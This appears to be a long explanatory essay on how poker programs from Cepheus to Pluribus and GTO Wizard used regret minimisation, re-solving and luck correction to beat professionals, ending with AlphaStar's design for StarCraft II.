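A simplified form of a three-card game from Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, shows what hidden cards change. Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Ann has a queen, which Ben can see. Ben is equally likely to have a king or a jack, and Ann doesn't know which. Ben can show his card at once, in which case the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other, or he can bet a second chip. If he bets, Ann either folds and loses one chip or calls and plays for two.

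If Ben bets only with kings, Ann will always fold. He wins one chip with a king and loses one with a jack, for an average of zero. If he bets every time, Ann will always call, and he again averages zero. But if he bets with every king and a third of his jacks, three out of four bets come from kings, so calling costs Ann an average of (3 × 2 − 2)/4, or one chip, the same as folding. Ben wins an average of a third of a chip per hand, whatever Ann does.

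Betting with a king is therefore worth more if Ben sometimes bets with a jack, even though he never holds both cards at once. In Go, the value of a position doesn't depend on how the players would have acted in other positions, so AlphaGo could search forward from the current board without considering positions that could no longer arise.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built Libratus and the later six-player program Pluribus, show how such a search fails in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one player chooses first, in secret, and calculates the value of each choice by assuming that the opponent will reply with the equilibrium strategy. Rock, paper and scissors all have a value of zero, so always playing rock looks as good as anything else, even though a real opponent would switch to paper and win every time.

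### Regret matching

Poker programs find good mixtures by keeping track of regret, which is how much better each alternative would have done. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching chooses each action next time with probability

P(action) = its positive total regret / sum of all positive total regrets

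If no action has positive regret, the player chooses at random. In the table, the player's second choice is scissors, which loses to rock.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrets from game 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probabilities for game 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regrets from game 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regrets | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probabilities for game 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

When both players use this rule, their strategies can keep changing in response to each other. But each player's average strategy over all the games approaches the equilibrium, which is to choose each option one third of the time.

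Suppose Ann has averaged *v* points per game against Ben, and each player's average regret is below some small number *ε*. Ann's low regret means that no fixed strategy would have earned her more than *v* + *ε* against the mix of strategies Ben played. Ben's low regret means that no fixed strategy of his would have held her below *v* − *ε* against her own mix. If both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2*ε* by switching strategy alone. As the regrets shrink towards zero, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. This argument works only in two-player zero-sum games, because it relies on Ben's gains being Ann's losses.

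### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A poker strategy has to cover an enormous number of situations, and listing every complete strategy to compare their regrets would be hopeless. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), introduced in 2007 by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, applies regret matching separately at each decision point. A decision point, *I*, includes everything the player can see, such as their own cards and the betting so far. It covers all the hands the opponent might have. After *T* rounds of self-play, the regret for an action *a* is

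*R*(*I*, *a*) = (1/*T*) × Σ *π*(*I*) × [*u*(*I*, *a*) − *u*(*I*)]

Here *u*(*I*, *a*) is the player's average result from always choosing *a* at that point, and *u*(*I*) is the average result from the current strategy. The weight *π*(*I*) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that point if the player tried to reach it. "Counterfactual" refers to this assumption that the player tries to reach the point. The sum runs over all rounds so far.

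Suppose Ann and Ben start by choosing at random. Ben bets half the time, so Ann's decision about calling has a weight of 0.5. Calling averages 0 and folding −1, while her random strategy averages −0.5. If we leave out the 1/*T*, which does not affect the proportions, her regret is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, for calling and −0.25 for folding. Only calling has positive regret, so she always calls in the next round.

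Ben holds a jack half the time, so the regrets for his choices with it are halved. Against Ann's random play, betting with a jack loses half a chip on average and showing it loses one, which gives regrets of 0.125 for betting and −0.125 for showing. In the next round he bets with every jack and loses two chips each time, because Ann now always calls. Showing would have lost one chip, so its regret rises by 0.5 to 0.375. In the third round he bets with a quarter of his jacks, since 0.125/(0.125 + 0.375) = 0.25. Over many rounds, his average strategy approaches betting with one jack in three, and Ann's approaches calling two bets in three.

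Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at each decision point, so a program can keep the whole-game regret low by reducing the regret at each point. Their upper limit on this regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting the limit to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

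### Grouping similar hands and bets

CFR has to store numbers for every decision point. Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them, and the no-limit game that researchers use has about 10¹⁶¹. Programmers therefore solved a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction, and used its solution to play the real one. One method groups similar hands, so the program plays a king-high flush exactly like a queen-high flush. Another allows only a few bet sizes and treats a $101 bet as a $100 bet.

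An equilibrium of the smaller game can be a poor strategy in the full one. Moravčík and colleagues report tests of four no-limit programs that relied on abstraction, including leading entrants in the 2016 computer championship. A fairly simple method of exploiting them won more than 3,000 mbb per hand, four times what they would have lost by always folding. The method had access to the programs' exact probabilities, which a human opponent would not have, but the losses show how large the programs' hidden weaknesses were.

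### Solving limit hold'em

In January 2015 a group led by Michael Bowling at the University of Alberta announced that it had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. Its program, Cepheus, did not group different hands or bets together. It used a faster version of CFR that resets negative regrets to zero, so the program can return to an action that has done badly as soon as it becomes useful. The calculation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days and went through the whole game 1,579 times.

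The group then calculated that a perfect opponent could win 0.986 mbb per hand against the finished strategy. To judge whether that mattered, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After those 61 million hands, luck would still leave a 95% margin of error of about 1 mbb per hand, so a lifetime of perfect play could not reliably show that Cepheus was beatable. The game is "essentially" solved in this sense. The calculation also proved that the dealer, who acts first before the shared cards appear and last afterwards, has an advantage of about 88 to 90 mbb per hand.

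Cepheus also made it possible to compare how earlier programs did in ordinary play with how exploitable they were.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) | Loss to a perfect opponent (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2008 | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 | 8 | 106 |

Polaris had narrowly beaten a team of professionals in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have beaten it by almost five times the margin that professionals consider sizable. The 2009 program did better than Polaris against Cepheus, but a perfect opponent could have won nearly twice as much from it as from Polaris. As with KataGo, good results against strong opponents were a poor guide to how badly a program could lose.

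Cepheus is the clearest example of superhuman play in this period under the strictest standard, because its worst case is known. No person can win more than 0.986 mbb per hand against it on average. A good human player might still win more from beginners than Cepheus would, because Cepheus does not adapt to their mistakes.

### What Claudico's loss showed

No-limit hold'em was far too large to solve this way. From 24 April to 8 May 2015, a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands of it against Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, four of the best heads-up specialists. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers put the players in pairs and dealt each hand twice, giving one player the cards that Claudico held against the other.

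The humans won by 92 mbb per hand. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, describes this margin as statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Ganzfried was one of Claudico's programmers, and his account is most useful for explaining how the program went wrong.

Claudico's biggest weakness, in Polk's view, was how it handled bets that were missing from its abstraction. It replaced each one with a nearby size, chosen partly at random. If an opponent bet 100 chips into a pot of 500, Claudico might treat this as a bet of 125 or, one time in six, as no bet at all. These errors carried over into later decisions. In one hand it had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but was playing as if it had put in about 7,000. It folded when it clearly should have called, since it needed only about a 25% chance of winning to make the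 call worthwhile.

Claudico also calculated a new strategy for the final betting round during play, using the actual pot size. Polk thought this was the strongest part of its game. The obvious next step was to do the same earlier in each hand.

### How to re-solve part of a hand safely

Hidden cards make poker difficult because the best strategy for one part of the game can depend on parts that the players never reach. Brown and Sandholm (2017) illustrate this with a coin game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Ann sees whether the coin landed heads or tails, but Ben does not. She can sell the coin, which on average earns her $0.50 if it landed heads and loses her $0.50 if it landed tails. Or she can make Ben guess how it landed, winning $1 if he is wrong and losing $1 if he is right.

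Ben should guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. With heads, Ann averages $0.50 (0.75 − 0.25) by letting him guess, the same as she would get by selling. With tails, she averages −$0.50 either way. She therefore cannot gain by choosing one option over the other. If the sale prices were reversed, Ben should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the rules and rewards of the guessing game would be the same.

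Claudico dealt with this by assuming that its opponent had followed the strategy calculated before the match, known as the blueprint. Suppose Ben's blueprint assumes that Ann makes him guess three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. When he has to guess, he then expects heads 60% of the time, so his best reply is always to guess heads. But Ann can switch to selling whenever the coin lands heads and making him guess only when it lands tails, which earns her an average of $0.75. Researchers call Claudico's method unsafe because it can produce a worse strategy than the blueprint.

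Safe re-solving adds a condition for each hand the opponent might hold. The program calculates how much that hand could have won against the blueprint, then looks for a new strategy that does not let the hand win more. The new strategy can represent the cards and bets in much finer detail, so it often leaves the opponent worse off.

Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, tested both methods in smaller poker games and found that unsafe re-solving can work very well but is unreliable. In one game, it cut the amount a perfect opponent could win from 91 to 5.5 mbb per hand, while the safe method cut it to 23. In another, unsafe re-solving raised that amount from 41 to 397, while the safe method lowered it to 10.

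### DeepStack

DeepStack, from Bowling's group in Alberta and colleagues in Prague, re-solved the game at every decision and never stored a complete strategy. During each hand, it tracked the probability that it would hold each possible pair of cards, given how it had played so far, and an upper limit on what the opponent could expect to win with each pair. These were enough to re-solve the rest of the hand safely. The program could therefore respond to a bet of any size without rounding it.

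Solving to the end of the hand would have taken too long, so DeepStack looked ahead only part of the way and used neural networks to estimate the rest. AlphaGo's value network gives one number for a position. DeepStack's networks also took in the probabilities of both players' possible cards, and estimated a value for every hand each player could have. The team trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations. DeepStack could then choose an action in under five seconds on one graphics card.

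In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played DeepStack online. Each agreed to play 3,000 hands, but only 11 finished. DeepStack won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands, more than four standard deviations above zero.

The team also used a method called AIVAT to remove much of the effect of luck from the results. When a lucky card appears, for example, AIVAT subtracts the estimated gain from it. It also averages over the other actions DeepStack might have chosen. This reduced the standard deviation by 85%, as much as playing about 44 times as many hands would have. The adjusted win rate was 486 mbb, more than 20 standard deviations above zero, and DeepStack beat 10 of the 11 finishers by a statistically significant margin.

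DeepStack was clearly better than this group, but the result is weaker evidence of how it compared with the best players. The participants had described themselves as professionals when they signed up, but Brown and Sandholm point out that they did not specialise in heads-up no-limit. Only the top three won prizes, of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, so most had little reason to keep concentrating once they fell behind. The group lost almost two thirds as much as it would have by folding every hand, which suggests that many of its members played badly.

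DeepStack's resistance to exploitation was perhaps more impressive. The method that had won over 3,000 mbb per hand against the older programs lost more than 350 against DeepStack. A better method might still have found a weakness, because the game was too large for anyone to calculate the perfect reply.

### Libratus

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opponents. For the first two betting rounds, it used a detailed blueprint that did not group any hands together. Re-solving that early would have taken too much computation because Libratus always calculated to the end of the hand, as *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains.

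From the third round on, Libratus re-solved the rest of the hand, considering every possible pair of cards separately. It used the unsafe method when it first reached that round and the safe method after that. If an opponent then bet an amount missing from its calculations, Libratus added that exact bet and solved again. In a small test game, a perfect opponent could win 1,465 mbb per hand against a program that rounded the bet, as Claudico had done, and 119 against one that solved again. Libratus also changed its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, so that its opponents had to keep adjusting.

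Most of Libratus's strength came from re-solving, which means recalculating its strategy during a hand. With only its blueprint, the strategy it computed before play, it lost to the previous best program by 8 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, well within the margin of error. With re-solving, it won by 63 mbb per hand, give or take 28.

Libratus still had to round unusual bets in the early rounds to sizes in its blueprint, so it repaired that part of its strategy overnight. Each evening it chose three first-round bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It calculated responses to them on a supercomputer and added those that were ready by morning. The repairs mostly filled gaps in Libratus's own strategy rather than modelling its opponents' habits, so they would also help against anyone else who used those bets.

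Over 20 days in January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against Kim and Les, who had both been on the team that beat Claudico, and two other leading specialists, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. The four players shared $200,000, with more going to those who did better. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand and finished ahead of each of them. If the hands are treated as independent, the *P* value is 0.0002, which corresponds to a true win rate of very roughly 70 to 225 mbb per hand. These figures are approximate because both sides changed their strategies during the match, but the margin is too large for this to cast doubt on the result.

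This is strong evidence that Libratus was superhuman on average at heads-up no-limit hold'em when both players start every hand with 200 big blinds. The specialists played an average of 30,000 hands each, which gave them much longer to look for weaknesses than Lee Sedol or Ke Jie had against AlphaGo. They did not find one that let them win, though their search was harder because Libratus could repair overnight some of the gaps they had found that day. No one knows how much a perfect opponent could have won against it.

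## Six-player poker: how Pluribus beat professionals

DeepStack and Libratus aimed for a Nash equilibrium because a two-player program that reaches one cannot lose on average. With six players, an equilibrium is much harder to find and gives far less protection against losing. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm therefore built Pluribus without proof that its strategy would avoid losing on average, and relied on games against professionals to show that it was strong.

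### Why an equilibrium helps less with more players

Nobody knows an efficient way to find an equilibrium in most games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum. A three-player zero-sum game can be as hard to solve as a two-player game that isn't zero-sum. Brown and Sandholm point out that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if a dummy player, who makes no choices, absorbs the difference between the others' gains and losses. With more than two players, even the best methods guaranteed to find an equilibrium can handle only a few strategies per player.

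A player with an equilibrium strategy might still do badly. In the heads-or-tails game described earlier, two players could hurt a third by both choosing heads. Players can also hurt one another by accident if they choose strategies from different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a place on a ring and wants to be far from the others.

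In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. This is not always true with more players. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each choose an hour on a clock face, and each wants to be as far as possible from the nearest rival. They are in equilibrium when they are four hours apart, at 12, 4 and 8, at 1, 5 and 9, at 2, 6 and 10, or at 3, 7 and 11. If each picks from a different set, Ann might choose 12, Ben 5 and Cara 10. Ann and Cara are then only two hours apart, and Ann would do better at 1 or 2. If all three pick an hour at random, they have a 1 in 72 chance of being evenly spaced.

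With six players, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) also no longer guarantees that a program's strategy will approach an equilibrium. The program's regret still shrinks as it trains, so on average it does as well as the best fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents, but those opponents are copies of itself. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who did not work on Pluribus, said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that the two-player methods had worked well with three players, but that it was unclear whether they could reach the top professional level.

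Poker is probably one of the easier multiplayer games in this respect. The rules forbid players to cooperate, and good players fold most hands at the start, so usually only a few remain for the later betting.

### The blueprint

Like Libratus, Pluribus calculated a blueprint before play. It used no human games. Cepheus, the program that solved limit hold'em, had gone through the entire game in every round of CFR. That was impossible in six-player poker, so Pluribus used Monte Carlo CFR, which learns from one sampled hand at a time.

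1. The program picks one player to update, then plays out a hand using all six players' current strategies.
2. It returns to each of that player's decisions and works out what the other actions would have led to. It can do this because it knows how its copies would respond.
3. It compares each action's result with the player's average result and adds the difference to that action's total regret.
4. Actions with higher regret become more likely, and the program moves on to another player.

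Suppose the player folds 50% of the time, calls 30% and raises 20%. In the sampled hand, folding is worth 0 chips, calling −100 and raising 200. The average is 0.3 × (−100) + 0.2 × 200, or 10 chips, so the regrets change by −10 for folding, −110 for calling and +190 for raising. Lucky cards may have made raising look too good in this hand, but such errors average out over many hands.

In the first rounds the copies play almost at random, so the regrets are misleading. Ordinary CFR counts every round equally, so the first round makes up 1% of the total after 100 rounds. Early in its training, Pluribus used a version that weights each round by its number, which would reduce that share to 0.02%. In 95% of rounds, it also skipped most actions with very bad regrets. Brown and Sandholm (2019) suspect in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the weighting made training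 about three times faster and that the skipping made it about twice as fast.

The blueprint was still rough. It allowed between one and 14 sizes for each raise, and after the first betting round it sorted the possible combinations of private and shared cards into only 200 groups per round. In the second round, each group contained more than 6,000 combinations on average. Pluribus therefore relied on the blueprint mainly in the first round, where the blueprint did not have to group different hands.

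### Looking only part of the way ahead

From the second round on, Pluribus recalculated its strategy during play. Libratus had done this by solving to the end of the hand, but the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of players, so Pluribus could stop its search earlier. Brown and Sandholm call this the most important improvement in Pluribus and estimate that it cut the necessary computing and memory by a factor of at least 100,000. If three or more players began the second round, the search stopped at the start of the third round or after the second raise, whichever came first. In later rounds, it still ran to the end of the hand.

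A poker search that gives a single score to each position where it stops can make a predictable strategy look safe, like always playing rock in the earlier example. DeepStack's neural networks avoided this problem, but training them required solving a huge number of poker situations, which would have taken even more computation with more players.

Pluribus instead let every remaining player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. One was the blueprint. The other three each multiplied the blueprint's probability of a different action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The example below uses invented numbers for the blueprint.

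| Way of continuing | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Biased towards folding | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Biased towards calling | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Biased towards raising | 11% | 33% | 56% |

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a few alternatives can be enough. Suppose Ann always plays rock, and Ben can either choose at random or make one option five times as likely as each of the others. If he favours paper, he plays it five times in seven and scissors one time in seven. Ann then loses an average of 5/7 − 1/7, or 4/7 of a point, so the search rates always playing rock as a bad strategy. If she plays all three options equally often, none of Ben's alternatives gains him anything.

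Just as Ben must choose without seeing what Ann has played, each player in Pluribus's search must pick the same continuation for all positions that look identical to that player. In Brown and Sandholm's earlier two-player version, only the opponent could choose among continuations. This made the program too cautious, so Pluribus could choose too.

### Playing every hand it might hold

Pluribus also had to avoid revealing its cards through its bets. It tracked the probability that each player, including itself, held each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards, based only on the betting and the shared cards. For example, if a player is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and would raise with 80% of the strong hands and 20% of the weak ones, a raise increases the probability of a strong hand from 50% to 80%.

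Before each action, Pluribus worked out what it would do with every pair of cards it might hold, then followed the strategy for the cards it actually had. This let it bet with a suitable mix of strong hands and bluffs.

Pluribus estimated opponents' cards by assuming they had been playing as it would have in their place. This made its search "unsafe" in the sense described for Claudico. Brown and Sandholm chose this method because it usually wins more in practice and ran about four times faster. To reduce the risk, Pluribus always searched from the start of the current betting round and allowed for opponents having played differently since then. Like Libratus, it searched again after any bet missing from its calculations.

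Pluribus never adapted to individual opponents, so it played the same way against a reckless bluffer as against someone who never bluffed. Brown and Sandholm argue that existing methods of exploiting opponents need too many hands to compete with people, and that a program using them usually becomes exploitable itself.

### How AIVAT removes luck

Even top professionals can lose money over 10,000 hands through bad luck. Brown and Sandholm reduced this problem with AIVAT, the method that DeepStack's team had used. As Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *AIVAT*, explain, it is useful when players make random choices and data is limited. For each card or action whose probabilities are known, it calculates

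corrected result = actual result − estimate for what happened + average estimate for everything that could have happened

Suppose the next card has a one-in-five chance of helping Pluribus. The program estimates that it will win 600 chips on average if the card helps and lose 100 if it does not, so the average estimate is 0.2 × 600 − 0.8 × 100, or 40. If the card helps and Pluribus wins 1,000 chips, its corrected result is 1,000 − 600 + 40, or 440. If the card does not help and Pluribus loses 200, its corrected result is −200 + 100 + 40, or −60.

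The correction is −560 one time in five and +140 four times in five, so it averages zero. It would average zero even if the estimates were poor, though poor estimates would remove less luck. AIVAT corrects for Pluribus's random choices in the same way and averages over the other cards Pluribus might have held. It cannot correct for human decisions, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

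AIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of about nine, so 10,000 hands gave roughly as much information as 90,000 would have without it.

### The two experiments

In the first experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five people at a time, drawn from a group of 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million at poker. They included Linus Loeliger, Greg Merson and all four of the specialists who had played Libratus. The players could take as long as they liked, and usually played several tables at once. Each had a fixed alias, so the others could track their habits without knowing who they were. The players shared $50,000, each earning between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on their results, adjusted for luck.

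In the second experiment, one professional faced five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands from home for $2,000, with another $2,000 for whoever did better. The copies could not team up against them, because they did not adapt and had no information about who their opponents were. To further reduce the effect of luck, the experimenters replayed every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* (2019) reports that Loeliger later played 5,000 hands in this format too.

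The table gives Pluribus's lead in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The *p* value is the chance of a result at least this good if Pluribus were only breaking even.

| Human players | Hands | Pluribus's lead | Standard error | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at a time, from a group of 13 | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
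| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
| Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | about 0.31 |

### Does the evidence justify "superhuman"?

Without the correction for luck, Pluribus lost chips in the first experiment. In *Playing the Player*, a white paper about their own poker program, Paterson and Sanders (2025) call Pluribus's results contentious and argue that 10,000 hands are too few. Their program's win rate varied by as much as 180 mbb between stretches of that length.

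That is a good reason not to rely on raw results, but a weaker objection to results corrected by AIVAT. Without the correction, the standard error would have been about 75 mbb, and a program with a true lead of 48 mbb would have lost chips about a quarter of the time. Paterson and Sanders also describe AIVAT as a measure of how closely Pluribus followed an ideal strategy. This is wrong, because the calculation starts with the chips Pluribus actually won or lost.

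Kim and Sandholm (2026) used the Pluribus hands to demonstrate a weakness in AIVAT in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. By adjusting the estimates after seeing the results, they could appear to prove that every player had won, or that every player had lost. They conclude that researchers must fix the estimates before looking at the data. They also say that the 2019 results were correct, but Sandholm worked on both papers, and outsiders cannot fully repeat the original calculation because Pluribus's action probabilities are not public.

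The first experiment is only moderately strong evidence, even if the correction was sound. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which tests only whether Pluribus was better. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1 mbb per hand to a win of 97. The players also played 13 more hands than planned, and including them would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb per hand. But the second experiment also favored Pluribus, and combining the results in the original paper gives a *p* value of about 0.002. Pluribus was very probably better than these professionals as a group.

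It is much less clear that Pluribus was better than the best professionals. A player can profit at a six-player table mainly by beating the weakest opponents. Six of the 13 professionals in the first experiment finished ahead after a simpler correction for luck, but their individual results were far too uncertain to compare with Pluribus's. Loeliger, whom many consider the world's best player of this form of poker, nearly broke even against five copies of Pluribus, but his true result could have been anything from a loss of about 25 mbb per hand to a win of 15.

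The players' motivation is another possible problem. Paterson and Sanders object that the players risked none of their own money, which can encourage people who have fallen behind to play wildly. Brown and Sandholm tried to prevent this by linking pay to luck-adjusted results and hiding the players' scores until the end. This removed most of the reason to gamble, although the sums were small for people who had won millions.

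Facebook AI argues that thousands of hands over several days gave the professionals "ample time to search for weaknesses and adapt". Pluribus's win rate stayed fairly steady over the 12 days. But the 13 players averaged only about 3,800 hands each, compared with 30,000 for each of Libratus's opponents, and *Rational AI* (2021) counts 67 separate games with an average of 149 hands. People had also played KataGo for years before a specially trained program revealed that it misjudged large rings of stones. Brown and Sandholm kept Pluribus's code private, so nobody else could train an opponent against it in the same way.

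The conditions also limited the result. Every player began each hand with 100 big blinds, whereas stacks in an ordinary cash game grow and shrink. Brown and Sandholm reset the stacks so they could treat each hand as a separate sample, and chose 100 because it is the standard buy-in. They also told the players not to collude. Two opponents working together might have done much better, and no theorem limits how much they could have won.

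The researchers respond to the missing guarantee by arguing that beating elite professionals is a better goal for six-player poker than reaching an equilibrium. Brown told Scientific American that he "would certainly characterize that as a superhuman performance". The evidence that Pluribus beat elite professionals is good for hands that start with 100 big blinds. Loeliger's result leaves open whether Pluribus was superhuman in the sense of being reliably stronger than the best individual player, and nobody knows how exploitable it was.

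### What professionals learned

Pluribus's play supported the conventional advice against "limping", which means entering a hand by calling the big blind instead of raising. It limped during training but gradually stopped, except in the small blind, where a player has already paid half the big blind.

Pluribus differed from professionals on "donk betting", in which a player calls in one betting round and then bets first in the next. A commenter on *Let's Read Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* explains why people consider this a mistake. The opponent has already shown strength and will often bet again, so a player whose hand has just improved can check and then raise after the opponent bets, whereas betting first gives away the improvement. Donk betting can make sense when the new card is much more likely to help the caller than the opponent, because the opponent may then be too cautious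 to bet.

Pluribus made donk bets far more often than the professionals did. The commenter suggests that people may avoid them because a good mix of donk bets is hard to work out and gains little. This is plausible, but nobody measured how much those bets contributed to Pluribus's winnings.

Michael Gagliano, one of the 13 professionals, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) that Pluribus made several plays people do not make, especially in its bet sizes. Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions truly at random, which people also try to do but rarely manage consistently. Professionals already studied with "solvers", programs that calculate balanced strategies for situations the user describes. The user has to choose which hands and bet sizes the solver considers, while Pluribus worked out the likely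 hands itself.

### Poker programs since 2019

Brown said in 2019 that he and his colleagues would "close the books on poker". They published an outline of the algorithm but withheld the code, because people could have used it to cheat in online games. The annual computer poker competition had ended in 2018. *SpinGPT* (2025) reports that newer approaches to multiplayer poker have not outperformed those based on CFR.

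Development continued in commercial software. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes GTO Wizard AI, a program from a company that makes poker training tools. It combines equilibrium-finding methods with neural networks trained by self-play, and calculates its strategy during the hand. It also handles varying stack sizes, tournaments and games with more than two players, so it covers many situations that the Pluribus experiments left out.

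In 2022 GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the last winner of the annual competition, by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual win rate at about 50 mbb per hand. Since 2026 researchers have been able to test their own programs against GTO Wizard AI online, and every language model in the first set of tests lost. But the Slumbot match and the online tests used only two-player poker, so they do not show whether GTO Wizard AI would beat Pluribus or the best professionals at a six-player table.

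Paterson and Sanders took the opposite approach with Patrick, a program that tries to exploit its opponents' habits. In early 2023 it played 64,267 hands online for real money, at stakes of one and two cents. It won 138 mbb per hand before the site's fees and 30 after them. Its opponents lost an average of 130 mbb per hand after fees, so the trial shows that a program can profit from weak players but doesn't show whether it could beat professionals.

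Researchers still use the 10,000 hands from Pluribus's first experiment. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) used them to test a standard file format for poker games. Kim and Sandholm used them to develop a correction for luck that gives less weight to hands where the estimates are uncertain. The correction reduced the number of hands needed for a given level of confidence by up to 43%, but it may slightly bias the result.

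## StarCraft II: how AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level

In StarCraft II, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010, players cannot see most of what their opponent is doing, much as poker players cannot see each other's cards. But poker players take turns and choose among a few kinds of action, while StarCraft II players give orders continuously and at the same time to armies of many units. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league on the game's official server. An earlier version had beaten each of two professionals 5–0, but critics objected that it controlled its units faster and more precisely than any person could.

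### A hidden map, no turns and thousands of orders

In the usual competitive game, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the players use to make buildings, more workers and an army. A player loses when all their buildings are gone. Each player chooses one of three "races" (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. Most professionals specialise in one.

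Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they must scout to find out what the opponent is building. They also wait a long time to learn whether a decision was good. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, and extra workers bought in the first minute may not give the player an advantage until several minutes later.

AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). There are so many because an order combines a type of action, any subset of the player's units, a target and a time. Arimaa, by comparison, has about 17,000 legal moves a turn.

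No single strategy in StarCraft II is best. A player who spends everything on workers will usually beat one who spends heavily on early defences, because defences produce no income. Early defences beat a quick attack with a small army, and a quick attack beats the player who bought only workers. Real matches have many more options, but these form similar cycles.

AlphaGo searched by working out the position after each move it considered. That is much harder in StarCraft, where a program can observe only part of the current position and both sides act at once. DeepMind therefore left search out of AlphaStar, whose network takes in what the program can observe and directly produces the next order.

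### Learning from human replays

Like the original AlphaGo, AlphaStar began by imitating people. DeepMind trained a policy network for each race to predict each human action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%.

The network receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with details such as position and health, plus a coarse map and the player's resources. A transformer compares the items on the list with one another. An LSTM retains information from earlier in the game, such as an enemy building that a scout saw two minutes ago. The network then chooses each action one part at a time, so it never has to compare all 10²⁶ combinations. It picks the type of action, how long to wait before looking at the game again, which units should act, and where.

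DeepMind measured the effect of these design choices by testing networks trained only to imitate human players against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of a human in the third-lowest of the seven leagues. The simplest network won no games. Letting the network choose its own delays raised the win rate to 7%, and a better way of picking units from the list raised it to 36%. Adding the transformer raised it to 71%, and linking each unit to its place on the map raised it to 87%. Further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players raised it to 96%.

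DeepMind also summarised the strategy in each human game, listing the first 20 units and buildings the player made and everything that appeared later. The network sometimes received this summary while learning to predict the player's actions. It could then carry out many different strategies on request, which became important in the next stage of training.

### Improving on imitation

After imitation learning, AlphaStar trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It also learned to estimate the result from any point in a game, as AlphaGo's value network did, but it used these estimates only in training, so they could draw on information from both sides. This made it much easier to judge whether an attack was a good idea, for example, because the defending army was visible. In one test, a program trained this way won 82% of its games against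 a fixed set of opponents, while one whose estimates used only its own side's information won 22%.

In a game with thousands of actions, it is also hard to tell which ones led to the win or loss. In AlphaGo's self-play, a loss counted against every move the loser had made. Vinyals and colleagues introduced the upgoing policy update (UPGO) to reduce this problem. It scores an action by what happened afterwards, up to the first later action that turned out worse than expected. From there it uses an estimate of the outcome instead of the actual result.

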